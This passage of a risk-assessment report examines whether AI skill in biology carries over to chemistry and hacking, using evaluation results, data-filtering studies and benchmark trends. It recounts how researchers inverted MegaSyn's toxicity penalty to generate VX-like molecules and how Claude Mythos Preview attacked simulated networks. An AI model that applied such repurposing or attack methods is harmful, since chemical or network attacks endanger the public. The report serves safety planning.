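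Chemistry scores can't show whether skill in biology carries over in the GPT-Rosalind models, because OpenAI also set out to improve their chemistry. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes the series as combining better tool use with a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. The emphasis on tools would also make a rise in hacking scores hard to interpret if a later model showed one. Practice at running software could have caused the rise, even if the software was for analysing genes.

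OpenAI has since trained a model for cybersecurity rather than biology. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that this model, a version of GPT-6 Astra called GPT-6 Cyber, did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. Counting attempted tasks separately removes much of the distortion caused by refusals. Biology tests of the same two models would show whether training in hacking carries over to biology. A more widely quoted comparison found that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 48.5% of the targets in one test and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. It is less useful here because the two were built on different general models.

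### A coding model tested on biology

Meta's Code World Model is a general-purpose model that heavily emphasizes writing and understanding software. It has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says it beats open models of similar size at software engineering and competes with much larger ones. Meta tested it for dangerous skills alongside three other models that anyone can download.

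| Test (% correct or solved) | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, multiple choice | 63.6 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
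| Hacking challenges, ten attempts at each | 25.0 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

Code World Model came last on hazardous biology and chemistry, but this doesn't show that learning to code made it worse at either. Meta was testing whether releasing the model would add to the risks from models already available, so it compared Code World Model with its rivals, not with an earlier version of itself. The rivals are also much bigger (Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, although it uses only 35 billion at a time), and the ADeLe team found that knowledge depends mostly on size.

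The protocol test is more interesting because Code World Model beat two larger models on it, and its lead over Qwen3-Coder was wider than the margins of error. Coding practice doesn't seem to explain the result, since Qwen3-Coder is also a coding specialist and came last, even though finding the step that ruins an experiment is a lot like debugging a program.

The results suggest that excellent coding skill doesn't automatically bring dangerous skill with it, even in hacking, which is much closer to coding than biology is. Meta gave the models ten practice computers to break into, and no model fully broke into any of them. Code World Model completed 41% of the intermediate steps on average, compared with 54% for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with no special focus on code. Code World Model also solved one of twelve separate tasks that involved attacking compiled programs. These scores may be too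 low, since Meta gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and didn't try retraining them for hacking.

Because Meta released the model's weights (its parameters), outsiders could train one copy further on biology, another on code and a third on something unrelated, then run the same tests on all of them. This would be a controlled experiment, unlike a comparison of rival models, because all the copies would start out identical.

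### Removing hazardous biology

Researchers can also do the reverse and remove biology from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of these models, they first used automatic filters to remove documents containing knowledge that could help someone create a biological threat.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology, and further training on related text restored the knowledge only slowly. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of skill in unrelated fields. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, which suggests they had lost particular facts but could read and reason about biology as well as before.

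In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic filtered out a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Anthropic found no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose.

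These experiments show that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge of biology without damaging the rest of the model. They are weaker evidence about biology as a whole because the filters left most ordinary biology in place. A model trained without any cell biology or genetics might lose something more general, such as practice at reasoning about complicated systems. Anthropic's experiment also can't show how removing biology affects skill in chemistry, because it removed hazardous material from both fields at once.

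A model with 6.9 billion parameters and no special training in security will fail nearly every realistic hacking task, with or without the biology filter. Removing biology from its training data therefore can't lower its score much, even if biology training helps larger models hack.

Filtering still matters a great deal to a planner who uses biology scores as a warning about other fields. If a developer filters hazardous biology out of its next model's training data but makes the model much more capable otherwise, the biology score could fall while hacking skill rises sharply. In the one-factor model, the missing knowledge counts as a field-specific effect, but a planner who saw only the biology score would conclude that the new model was safer in every field.

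### Training models to reason

Most of the evidence so far concerns models' knowledge. Training can also change how they work through a problem, and a better way of checking intermediate steps could help in any field. Developers mainly use two training methods. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the approaches that led to correct results more likely.

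Huan and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that whether training in mathematics improves other skills depends on the training method. They first tested more than 20 open models already tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or imitation. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also did well outside mathematics, while those trained by imitation often lost general skills.

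Imitation had changed the models' internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning had. This makes some sense, because reinforcement learning makes successful answers the model can already produce more common, whereas imitation trains the model to write like somebody else, even where its own way worked better.

What a model already knows also seems to affect how much it gains from training in other fields. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, with answers that a program can check. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on problems from other fields. To get much better at logic, simulation or tables, they needed practice in that field. Mathematics,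 code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, so practice in other fields may be enough to bring out skill the models already partly have.

These results suggest that the effect of biology training on hacking skill probably depends on the training method. A model that learns biology by imitating experts' answers may get no better at hacking and could get worse. Reinforcement learning on difficult biology problems might help, particularly with the coding part of hacking, because models see so much code in their initial training. Neither study tested this directly by training a model on biology alone and then measuring its hacking skill.

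Biology also has relatively few problems that a program can check in seconds. A real experiment can take weeks, so developers who want quick feedback have a reason to train models on computational tasks, such as analysing genetic data. Those tasks involve a lot of programming. If a model got better at hacking after this training, the developer would need to compare it with a model trained on similar programming tasks without the biology to tell whether the biology or the programming was responsible.

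Both studies relied on Qwen models, which may have made reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded one Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Some of the gains in Qwen models may therefore come from bringing out habits they already had, which other models may lack.

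### Why specialised biological models don't learn to hack

All the models above read and write ordinary text, so training on one subject could in principle affect performance in another. Specialised biological models don't have ordinary text as a shared format across subjects.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released with several partners in 2025, was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters (Brixi et al., 2025, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). It learns to predict each letter from the ones before it, and its predictions improve as it learns the regularities of genomes. After training, it can estimate whether a mutation is out of place or write new DNA one letter at a time. The training doesn't reward it for learning what a password is or how a web server handles a request.

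Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and how they interact with DNA, RNA, ions and small drug-like molecules, according to Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold*. It takes a list of molecules and produces an arrangement of their atoms, with estimates of how reliable that arrangement is. During training, software scrambles the known positions of atoms and the model learns to restore them. AlphaFold 3 cannot understand software, issue commands or react to the results, all of which a model must do to hack a computer.

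Making these models bigger wouldn't give them hacking skills. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, more than Code World Model, but it was trained on DNA. A better DNA predictor trained on ten times as many genomes would still have no training on software. Planners can therefore dismiss transfer from biology training to hacking much more confidently for this kind of model than for GPT-Rosalind.

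The barrier is much weaker in the other direction. General-purpose models train on text that covers proteins and DNA, and OpenAI's models can already design proteins. The Decoder also describes a free plug-in that connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 biology databases and tools, including AlphaFold. If such a combination could both design a protein and break into a computer, the hacking skill would come from the language model.

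Specialised models can also gain from training in another science when the data have a similar structure. Shirley Ho's *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) describes an experiment that compares a model trained on field A and then field B with one trained only on field B, using the same amount of computing for each. In small and medium-scale tests of this kind in fluid dynamics, early training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's later work on aerodynamics or astrophysics.

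Blood and air obey many of the same physical laws, so this partly reflects shared subject matter. It suggests that a specialised biological model is more likely to transfer to chemistry, which overlaps with biology at the level of molecules, than to computer security. People can also redirect a model deliberately, as researchers did when they turned a drug-discovery model toward toxicity, but that is reuse of a method rather than transfer.

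Ho points out that nobody has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge transfers between sciences. The two-model experiment is expensive and usually compares only one pair of fields, whereas a general-purpose model trains on thousands of subjects. She suggests also measuring how performance in one field changes as researchers add more data from another. This could reveal benefits that appear only with enough data, which a single comparison would miss.

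### From small models to the largest ones

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the models date from 2025. Current models are far better at hacking. Meta concluded from its tests that the leading language models of the time struggled to attack compiled programs from start to finish. OpenAI's researchers have since used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security.

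Transfer could be stronger in larger models, because a small model may store biology and programming as separate collections of facts and routines, while a larger one may have room to learn methods that work for both. It could also be weaker, because the largest models have already practiced so much mathematics and code that biology problems may add little to their general reasoning. Experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model can't show which effect is bigger.

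The finding that dangerous biological facts are separate from other skills is the most likely to hold for large models. Filtering experiments showed this in small models, and the results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a large model, are consistent with it, since added life-science training brought no reported gain in hacking. The findings about reasoning are less certain because they depend heavily on one family of models, and a company that trains its model on a dozen fields at once may get different results from researchers who train on one field.

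When a company trains a general-purpose model further on biology, a planner should therefore expect little change in its hacking skill, but she has good reason to ask how the training was done. Months of reinforcement learning on long computational problems should worry her more than training on a collection of expert answers about proteins. She should also ask for the original model's hacking scores, the number of tasks in the test, and how often each model refused. The company will usually have this information already and could publish it with little effort.

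## Biology and chemistry

AI skill in biology is more likely to carry over to chemistry than to any other field. The two share subject matter, since cells run on chemical reactions and people who develop medicines use both fields, so a model that has learned biology may already know some chemistry. Methods can carry over too, because people can give software built to find medicines a harmful goal. A model could show one kind of carryover without the other.

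### Where the fields meet and where they part

Toxins, the poisons that living things make, belong to both biology and chemistry. With snake venom, for example, a biologist can study the snake and the genes behind the venom, and a chemist can study the venom's molecules like any others. The venom doesn't grow or spread outside the snake.

Biology and chemistry also overlap in the study of drugs. Many medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. To predict the effect, a researcher needs to know what the protein does, which is biology, and how the molecule behaves, which is chemistry. Many poisons work the same way. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* describes how researchers found that mustard gas, a First World War weapon, had suppressed the bone marrow of exposed soldiers, which made it a promising treatment for some blood cancers.

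Biology and chemistry differ most in how people produce a harmful agent and how much of it they need. A pathogen multiplies inside its hosts, so a small amount can become a large one, while the harm a chemical can do is limited by the quantity released. Biologists grow organisms from a living sample, whereas chemists build a compound from simpler materials through a series of reactions. Skill at keeping cells alive is of little help in choosing those reactions.

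In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) describe misuse as a chain from the intention to do harm through design, manufacture and testing to use. Each step is a barrier that takes expertise or resources to overcome. They place the steps specific to chemistry in manufacture, where someone has to plan the synthesis, obtain the starting materials, make the compound, purify it and produce enough of it. Most biology tests don't cover these steps.

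Governments also control different materials in the two fields. In biology they restrict access to dangerous pathogens, and some companies that make custom DNA check what customers order. In chemistry they restrict certain compounds and the ingredients for making them. If a model could help someone get around one set of controls, planners can't assume that it would help with the other.

Subject matter shared with biology can make a chemistry score misleading. Suppose a chemistry exam has 100 questions, of which 30 cover topics shared with biology, such as toxins, drug action and binding, and 70 cover synthesis and other chemistry. A model correctly answers half of the shared questions and 40% of the rest, so it scores 15 + 28 = 43. After further training on biology, it correctly answers 80% of the shared questions and does no better on the others, so its score rises to 24 + 28 = 52. The model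 has learned some chemistry, but it is no better at helping someone make a chemical.

### The MegaSyn experiment

The best-known case of method reuse between medicine and chemical weapons began with a conference invitation. Switzerland's Spiez CONVERGENCE conference series has followed developments on the border between biology and chemistry since 2014, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that in 2020 the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, and its researchers had never thought about the question.

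The company's software, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores them using other models that predict their effects in the body. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on the intended protein and loses points for predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, two of the company's scientists, reversed the penalty so that toxicity also earned points, and steered the search toward molecules similar to the nerve agent VX.

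In under six hours, MegaSyn generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the scoring models predicted to be more toxic than VX. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins, showed that the training data had contained none of these nerve agents.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the researchers didn't check whether a chemist could make them. Uneasy about how far they had already gone, they also decided not to narrow the list down by computer. The toxicity of the new molecules is therefore only a prediction, from models working on compounds unlike those they were trained on. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, rightly states that the experiment established how easily people can redirect a drug-design model, and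 that the danger of this doesn't depend on whether these particular molecules are poisonous.

#### What the critics said

Several critics accepted the result but doubted that it mattered. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, pointed out that anyone in computational drug design already knew that a model for avoiding toxicity can also be used to seek it. He thought an AI-designed chemical weapon was very unlikely to become a real threat, because the models of the time couldn't reliably judge whether a compound was practical to make and a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. He also saw little reason for anyone to want a new nerve agent when the old ones are deadly enough, and noted that existing antidotes should work on new agents that act in the same way.

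Asimov Press made a related argument from medicine. A proposed drug faces problems of stability, raw materials and manufacturing, which is partly why AI hasn't produced a flood of miracle cures. A proposed poison would face most of the same problems. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, ideas that looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation would be premature until someone had shown that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative sciences at Johns Hopkins, responded to this kind of doubt by saying that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

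The critics make the stronger case about MegaSyn itself. A list of molecules helps with design, which is not the main obstacle for a weapon-maker who can use a known agent. But their case depends on the later steps staying hard, and general-purpose models may make those steps easier. Campbell and colleagues cite examples of language models helping to synthesize dangerous compounds. If one model suggests a molecule and another helps somebody with the laboratory work, the danger comes from using the two together.

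#### What the experiment shows about transfer

MegaSyn was a chemistry model from the start. It designed small molecules, and the company had already used it to look for medicines that act on the same protein as VX. The researchers changed its goal but barely changed its subject matter, which is why the work took so little time. For the same reason, the experiment is poor evidence that someone could do the same with a model that reads DNA or designs proteins.

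MegaSyn's dangerous knowledge was in its toxicity predictor, which was included for safety. A better predictor makes medicines safer, but it also makes a deliberate search for toxic molecules more effective. A developer therefore can't remove the risk by making the predictor worse without also making accidental harm from medicines more likely.

#### What followed

The company published its account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. According to Ekins's slides, the researchers censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details. The White House and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls, later received briefings, and the FBI telephoned. In 2023 the researchers published ten recommendations, including ethics training, controlled access to models, and keeping a person involved in design. Ekins credits the publication with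 getting more people to discuss misuse, but in his slides he also asks whether the account should have been published at all.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, took up AI more broadly. It held a conference with Morocco in October 2024, and its working group on AI began in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March 2026.

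Researchers have also looked for technical protections. The obvious one is to leave dangerous compounds out of the training data, but a model that predicts a number can extend a pattern beyond its examples. A model that has seen the prices of only small and medium-sized houses can still predict that a mansion will be expensive. Campbell and colleagues therefore tried adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data instead. They wanted a model for which

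E[(f̂ − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f̂ − y)² | s = 0]

f̂ is the model's prediction, y is the true value, E is the average over many cases, and s is 1 for sensitive compounds and 0 for all others. The model should therefore make much larger errors on the sensitive compounds than on the rest.

Adding errors to the data made predictions worse in the sensitive region, but leaving that region's data out didn't stop the model from extrapolating. The most realistic experiment predicted how readily compounds dissolve in fat, so the experiments haven't yet shown that the method works for toxicity. The method is also meant to hinder individuals and small groups, since a state could collect its own data.

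Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data worked on language models because it removed particular facts. A chemical prediction model may not need to have seen the dangerous compound, so a developer's assurance that it filtered the training data is worth less for this kind of model.

### A general-purpose model reads molecular spectra

Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (June 2026) appears at first to be evidence that skill carries over to chemistry. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model with no fine-tuning specific to chemistry, did as well as or better than chemists' specialist software at interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. An NMR machine probes a sample with a magnetic field and radio waves and records a row of peaks. The position of each peak depends on the surroundings of particular hydrogen or carbon atoms, so a chemist can use the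 peaks to check which molecule is in the sample.

Kamber (2026), an Anthropic chemist, gives the full account in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*. He chose 20 compounds, five from each of four chemical families, from papers published after the models' training data ended, and fixed the list before running any tests. Three Claude models and two specialist programs, ChemDraw and MestReNova, then predicted each compound's spectrum from its structure. Each Claude model predicted each spectrum three times because its answers vary.

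Kamber also gave Opus 4.7 the reverse problem, which is harder. For each of 15 compounds, the model received the spectra and molecular formula and could propose up to three structures on each of three attempts. For the seven most complicated compounds, it also received the structure of the chemists' starting material.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Specialist software | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of hydrogen peaks | Average error of 0.079 parts per million, the lowest of any tool | Higher errors | MestReNova's score covers only 267 of 401 hydrogens |
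| Position of carbon peaks | Average error of 1.37 | 1.48 for MestReNova | Kamber counted a prediction as correct within 1.0 |
| Spacing within split peaks | 80–84% within half a hertz (range for the three Claude models) | 26–35% | Only 33 measured values |
| Structure from spectrum, 8 simpler compounds | Correct in all 24 attempts | No comparison | Up to three guesses per attempt |
| Structure from spectrum, 7 harder compounds | Correct in 18 of 21 attempts | No comparison | Starting material supplied |

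The claim that Claude matches the two programs at predicting spectra is reasonably well supported for compounds like these, though the sample is small. On carbon, the average errors of both Claude and MestReNova exceeded Kamber's margin. ChemDraw predicted a larger share of the peaks than any other tool. It scored badly on peak shape, which Kamber calls an artefact of the scoring, partly because it gave a definite answer where the original chemists had only written "multiplet".

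The reverse task, proposing structures from a list of peaks, has no baseline because neither program does it. Other software does, including a machine-learning tool that Stanford advertises as predicting a full structure from the same simple kind of spectrum, without the molecular formula. The results show that Claude can do the task, but not that it outperforms specialised tools like this one, because it wasn't compared with them.

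When Claude wasn't given the starting material, it could repeat the same reasoning on the hardest structures without ever settling on an answer. The models also had trouble placing one difficult hydrogen peak, which belongs between 6.8 and 7.9 parts per million. Opus 4.7 put it slightly too low, Opus 4.6's guesses varied widely, and Sonnet 4.6 put it between 10 and 13.

#### Transfer or general capability?

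The experiment gives no evidence of transfer from biology, because it didn't vary how much biology the models had learned. The initial training of a general-purpose model includes a great deal of chemistry, so Claude may have learned to interpret spectra from that, even without chemistry-specific fine-tuning.

General capability probably accounts for part of the result. The three models ranked in the order expected from their general capability, and working out a structure from a spectrum requires fitting many clues together. But three models from one company are a very small sample, and a stronger model may also have been trained on more chemistry. The test for a special link between biology and hacking, which subtracts the score that general capability predicts, would also work for biology and interpreting spectra.

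Anthropic's later post *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in each field. In the biology experiment, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets, and laboratory tests confirmed success on 14. Both models used specialised protein-design models, an example of chaining. In the chemistry experiment, Claude Opus 5 analysed raw instrument files from a single sample and measured its purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's measurement of 96.33%.

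Different models did the two jobs, so the post can't show that skill in one comes with skill in the other. The post also reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded on a difficult target where Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. If general capability doesn't reliably predict success from one protein to the next, planners should expect it to be even less reliable between biology and chemistry.

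Reading spectra is also fairly different from the steps that would be most worrying, because it tells a chemist what a sample contains after somebody has made it. Anthropic says it is still working out how to assess skill at planning a synthesis, so a good result on spectra shouldn't count as evidence of that skill.

### One risk category or two

OpenAI and Anthropic each use a single set of thresholds for both biological and chemical weapons. Some specialists in chemical risk object that chemistry is overlooked in the joint category. The newsletter writer osint4cbrne argues in *Mind the Chemical Gap* (2026) that AI safety tests measure biological risk in detail and "mostly look away" from chemical weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also says that chemical risk has been evaluated less. Campbell and colleagues see the same imbalance in two decades of work on dual-use research.

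Supporters of the joint category can point to overlap between the two fields. If the categories were separate, toxins would be hard to place, and a developer might leave them out of both. A system that screens requests or verifies users can also cover both pathogens and nerve agents. The worst case in biology is more severe than in chemistry, and biology will often be the reason a developer adopts strict protections. A joint rating then extends those protections to chemistry without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous there, which lets a company with few expert evaluators be careful with little extra work.

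Using biology as the indicator for both fields works only while models reach the threshold in biology first. A model trained on filtered biology data and a lot of chemistry might do badly on the biology tests but plan syntheses well, and a company relying on those tests would leave chemistry unprotected. Building a model this way would have been unusual before 2025, but developers now deliberately filter biology data, and several are working to improve their models' chemistry.

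The argument for testing chemistry separately from biology is that the two fields involve some different steps. Pathogen experts will tend to write tests about growth, transmission and immunity, and may not think to ask about purification or scaling up a reaction. Questions about notorious poisons don't fill this gap, because a model can identify a compound as deadly without being able to help anyone make it. osint4cbrne adds that nobody tests how well models help with detection, which is what defenders need most. The NMR results suggest that such tests would be worth having, since identifying unknown compounds is a large part of detection.

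Chemical attacks can't kill on the scale of a pandemic, so a company trying to prevent the worst catastrophes has good reason to focus its evaluations on biology. This argument is much weaker for an emergency service. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent it had made, in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. An attack of that size falls below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a city would still want to plan for it. Campbell and colleagues use the cult as their example of a group with moderate resources. Such groups might gain the most from AI help.

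Much of this dispute is about tests rather than labels. The best arrangement seems to be for developers to keep one joint threshold for deciding on safeguards but publish chemistry results separately, as Anthropic partly did with its small trial of PhD chemists. The joint threshold protects against gaps where the two fields meet, and separate results would reveal a model that was better at chemistry than at biology. International law already takes a similar approach. Biological and chemical weapons have separate treaties, and Switzerland started its conference series because discoveries keep falling between them.

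### Inferring chemistry from a biology score

Meta tested four downloadable models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and they ranked in the same order in biology and chemistry. The order was different in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss-120b fell from second place to last. With only four models, this is limited evidence about how closely biology and chemistry scores are related.

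The matching order in biology and chemistry fits the idea that biology is closer to chemistry than to hacking, but four models would finish in the same order by luck 1 time in 24. The gaps between models also differed between the two subjects. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were 0.1 points apart in biology and 3.2 apart in chemistry, while Qwen3-Coder led Code World Model by 5.1 points in biology and only 1.3 in chemistry. A planner could have used the biology scores to predict which models would score higher on hazardous chemistry, but not the size of the gap in either pair.

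A high biology score is a good reason to expect a general-purpose model to know about toxins, drug action and binding. It is a weaker reason to expect skill at synthesis, which should be judged mostly from the model's general capability. A low biology score is reassuring about chemistry only if the developer didn't filter biology out of the training data and the model didn't refuse the questions.

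An assessor of a specialised model should look at what the model takes as input. A model that handles only DNA can't propose a small molecule, however high its biology score. A drug-design model can propose one, and its developer may never have run the biology or chemistry tests that companies run on chatbots. The assessor should also ask who can download the model and change its goal, because changing the goal was all the work required in the MegaSyn case.

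## Biology and cybersecurity

Biology and cybersecurity share few facts, and few methods from one are useful in the other. Knowing how a virus enters a cell, for example, doesn't help someone break into a computer network. If an AI model's skill in biology is connected to its skill at hacking, the connection almost certainly comes from a common cause, training transfer or chaining.

The best direct evidence suggests that training a model in biology does not make it better at hacking. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further on life-science material and reported no gain in hacking. A more plausible link is that both skills depend on general capability. If so, they should improve at roughly the same times, which can be checked against the models released in 2025 and 2026.

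### Skills that both fields use

Hacking and biological research overlap more in how the work is done than in the knowledge they require. In both, people plan a long series of steps, run software, make sense of messy data and change the plan when a step fails. A model that gets better at this kind of work should get better at parts of both fields.

Some biology tests depend heavily on programming skill. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model does scientific work in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer, where much hacking also happens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra. In ReproBAIT, a test by SecureBio, the model rebuilds published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, which is largely a programming job. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards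 scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool, and a score above 100% beats the published result.

Other biology tests need almost none of these skills. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, the model only has to answer hard questions about laboratory work.

The one-factor model can represent this with one more term:

score = b + a × g + c × h + e

Here h is skill at long tasks on a computer, and c is the number of points that each extra unit of h adds on a given test. Suppose c is 20 for a hacking test, 10 for a test of biological data analysis and 1 for a set of virology questions. A new model with one more unit of h and the same g would gain that many points on each test. A planner who looked only at the virology score would miss nearly all of the change, even though h raises scores in both hacking and biology.

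### The order of OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. It did the same for cybersecurity about seven months later, and moved cybersecurity up to Critical about seven months after that.

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High |
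| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical |

Someone who watched only the biology rating would have had no notice of the cybersecurity rating's rise to Critical. After July 2025, the biology rating stayed the same for sixteen months while the cybersecurity rating rose twice. The first two rows do seem to support the idea that biology gives early warning for other fields, since a planner who took the July 2025 biology rating as a sign of danger in every field would have correctly expected a High rating in cybersecurity.

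Even biology's early lead is weak evidence, because the order in which models cross two thresholds depends on where the company set them. If OpenAI had used the tools of 2025 instead of 2021 as its baseline for High in biology, models might have reached that threshold after the one for cybersecurity.

It is also harder to show that a model has reached the Critical threshold in biology than in cybersecurity. Evaluators can watch a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, because everything it needs is on a computer. A similar demonstration in biology would require a laboratory and might mean creating a new kind of threat, which no responsible evaluator would try. Biology may therefore still be rated High partly because evidence for Critical is harder to collect.

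The dates also depend on how much proof OpenAI required. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July 2026, says OpenAI was "treating" three models as High in both fields. A month later, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity skill in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology skills. In September, OpenAI (2026) said without qualification that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

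A model can also improve a great deal in biology while its rating stays at High. VCT scores on SecureBio's chart rise from late 2023 to late 2026, a period that includes all sixteen months in which the rating did not change. If biology gives any early warning, a planner is more likely to find it in the scores than in the ratings.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in April 2026 but considered its hacking ability too dangerous for an ordinary release. The company says this ability came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy rather than from security training. If so, a model can become dangerous in a field its developer wasn't working on, and planners can't rule out a jump in hacking ability just because a company has no programme to develop it.

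The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview by letting it attack simulated systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

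AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. This one, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

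The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

#### Whether the jump was exceptional

Models had been improving at hacking for years, but Mythos Preview was better at it than the recent trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, built much like the general Epoch Capabilities Index, and extrapolated from the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval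 of 1 to 5 months.

Nearly all of those benchmarks measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure about the other task, finding the flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had given those organisations and others up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

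Epoch AI measured the size of the jump, but that measurement doesn't show what caused it. If general capability explained all of it, Mythos Preview should have been about as far ahead of trend in fields unrelated to security. AI skill in biology also seems to have been improving, since Anthropic found it much harder than with earlier models to conclude that Mythos 5, the next model in the family, fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons.

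Anthropic's account is also consistent with training transfer, because hackers work with code. A model that practices repairing programs learns how they fail, even if the developer doesn't call this security training. Meta's Code World Model was excellent at programming but unremarkable at hacking, so coding skill alone doesn't seem to be enough, though it might be when combined with better reasoning and more autonomy. These three gains would help unevenly in biology. Better coding helps with genetic data and autonomy helps with long experiments, but a virology exam mostly tests knowledge.

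### How GPT-6.2 Astra did at hacking

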